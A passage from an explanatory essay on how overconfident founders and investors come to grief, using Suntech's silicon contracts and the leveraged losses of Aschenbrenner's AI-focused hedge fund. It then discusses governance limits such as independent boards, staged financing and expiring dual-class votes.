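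Then new silicon factories opened and the financial crisis reduced demand. The market price fell below $100 within about a year, and to around $20 by the end of 2012. Suntech was still committed to paying more than its newer rivals did, and getting out of the MEMC contract in 2011 cost it about $120 million.

Shi was right that the world would want far more solar power. Installations in 2012 were more than four times those in 2008. But he also needed silicon to stay scarce. That depended on how quickly other companies could build factories, which his knowledge of how to make a good solar cell did little to help him predict.

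It isn't clear that he was unusually overconfident. Many rivals signed similar contracts, and some of the buying was protection against a shortage, since a panel maker without silicon has idle factories. A more cautious founder could have contracted for part of the supply and bought the rest later at the market price.

Silicon was only one cause of Suntech's failure. The company had borrowed heavily to expand, panel prices collapsed, and in 2012 it said that €560 million of German government bonds, which were supposed to protect it against losses on a loan guarantee, might never have existed. Shi stepped down as chief executive that August. In March 2013 the board replaced him as chairman, a decision he disputed, and later that month Suntech failed to repay $541 million of bonds.

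### Right about AI, wrong about borrowing

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, shows how a person can be right about where the world is heading and still lose a fortune by betting too much on it. He hadn't built a technology company before he started the fund, so his case isn't evidence about successful founders.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned a widely read essay about the future of AI into an investment plan. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (Goldman, 2025) reports that his fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025. Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, were among its early backers. The fund bought shares in companies that make memory chips or run data centres, and borrowed heavily to buy more. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* puts its reported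 gain for the first half of 2026 at 439%.

In July, AI shares dropped sharply. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. The fund had also bet against software companies, whose shares rose (张, *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*). At the end of the month, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public holdings, worth about $16 billion, for more than 10% below the market price. The market recovered right afterwards, according to The Decoder.

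Sen and Saini (2026) report from Aschenbrenner's letter to investors that the fund lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. An investment of $100 at the start of January was worth about $539 at the end of June and $178 a month later, while $100 invested at the end of June was worth $33 at the end of July.

Roytburg puts the fund's borrowing at three to four times its own money. A simpler example shows why that matters. Three investors each have $100 and buy the same shares, which fall by 20% and then return to their old price. One borrows nothing. The other two each borrow $200, so each holds $300 of shares, and their banks cap their holdings at three times their own money.

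| Investor | Own money after the fall | Own money after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows nothing | $80 | $100 |
| Borrows $200, then sells half the shares to satisfy the bank | $40 | $70 |
| Borrows $200, then has to sell everything at a 10% discount | $16 | $16 |

All three were right about the shares, and only the one who hadn't borrowed could afford to wait.

Overconfidence makes this mistake more likely, because the right amount to hold depends on how good the investment is. If $f$ is the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money, $m$ is the average yearly return above the cost of borrowing, and $s$ is how much returns vary from year to year, the investor's money will typically grow each year, over and above interest, by roughly

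$$g = fm - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2s^2$$

The best choice is $f = m/s^2$. Suppose some volatile technology shares return 20% a year above interest ($m = 0.2$) and vary by 50% ($s = 0.5$). Then the best $f$ is 0.8, so even an investor who estimates the return correctly should borrow nothing and keep a fifth of their money in something safe. An investor who thinks the return is 40% will choose 1.6 and typically gain nothing over interest. An investor who holds three times their own money in these shares would typically lose about 41% a year. That holding would make sense only if they expected a return of 75% a year above interest.

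Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter that the fund had removed all its borrowing and remained "very optimistic" about its portfolio. He also wrote that the fund had come closer to permanent losses than was acceptable. He may well be right about AI, but that problem came from how much the fund held, and more research on AI wouldn't have fixed it.

### What limits the damage

A board can stop an overconfident founder without changing the founder's mind. In *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014) studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that brought more independent directors onto boards and made companies disclose more.

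Before the rules, overconfident chief executives invested more aggressively than others. Afterwards they invested less, took less risk and paid more cash to shareholders. Their acquisitions turned out better and their companies became more profitable. Overconfident executives whose companies already met the new requirements didn't change in these ways, which suggests that the rules made the difference, not just the end of the technology boom. The study covers listed companies, though, and a start-up whose board consists of the founder and friends doesn't have this protection.

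A co-founder can help earlier, since someone with an equal stake can object without worrying about being fired. But people who quit their jobs together to pursue an idea may well share illusions about it.

Investors can also provide money in stages. A project that costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of earning $200 million loses $30 million on average if investors pay for it all at once, though a founder who thinks the chance is 50% expects it to make $50 million. Suppose instead that the first $5 million pays for a trial that all good projects and one in five bad ones would pass. If investors provide the other $45 million only after a pass, the project makes $2.4 million on average. This works even if the founder still believes the chance is 50%, as long as somebody else decides whether to release the money.

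Founders who spend their own money have to impose these limits on themselves. A billionaire who puts 1% of their fortune into each of several strange ideas can be badly wrong about all of them and still keep most of their fortune.

Many technology founders have kept enough votes that their other shareholders can't overrule them. If a founder owns 10% of a company in shares that carry ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one, the founder has about 53% of the votes and the other shareholders can't replace the board. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of ownership, the more often managers made acquisitions that cost shareholders money.

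Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't remove him. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking him to limit spending on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for virtual worlds, to $5 billion a year. The division building it lost about $16 billion the following year. Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs within weeks of the letter, however, so a falling share price can influence even a founder with that much control. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, then reached a record high in January 2024, mostly because of its advertising business. Shareholders might have regretted removing him in 2022, even if they were right about the metaverse.

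Some companies set their founders' extra votes to expire, often seven to ten years after the company goes public. This gives a founder time to prove an unpopular idea right and lets shareholders decide later whether the founder's judgment still deserves so much trust.
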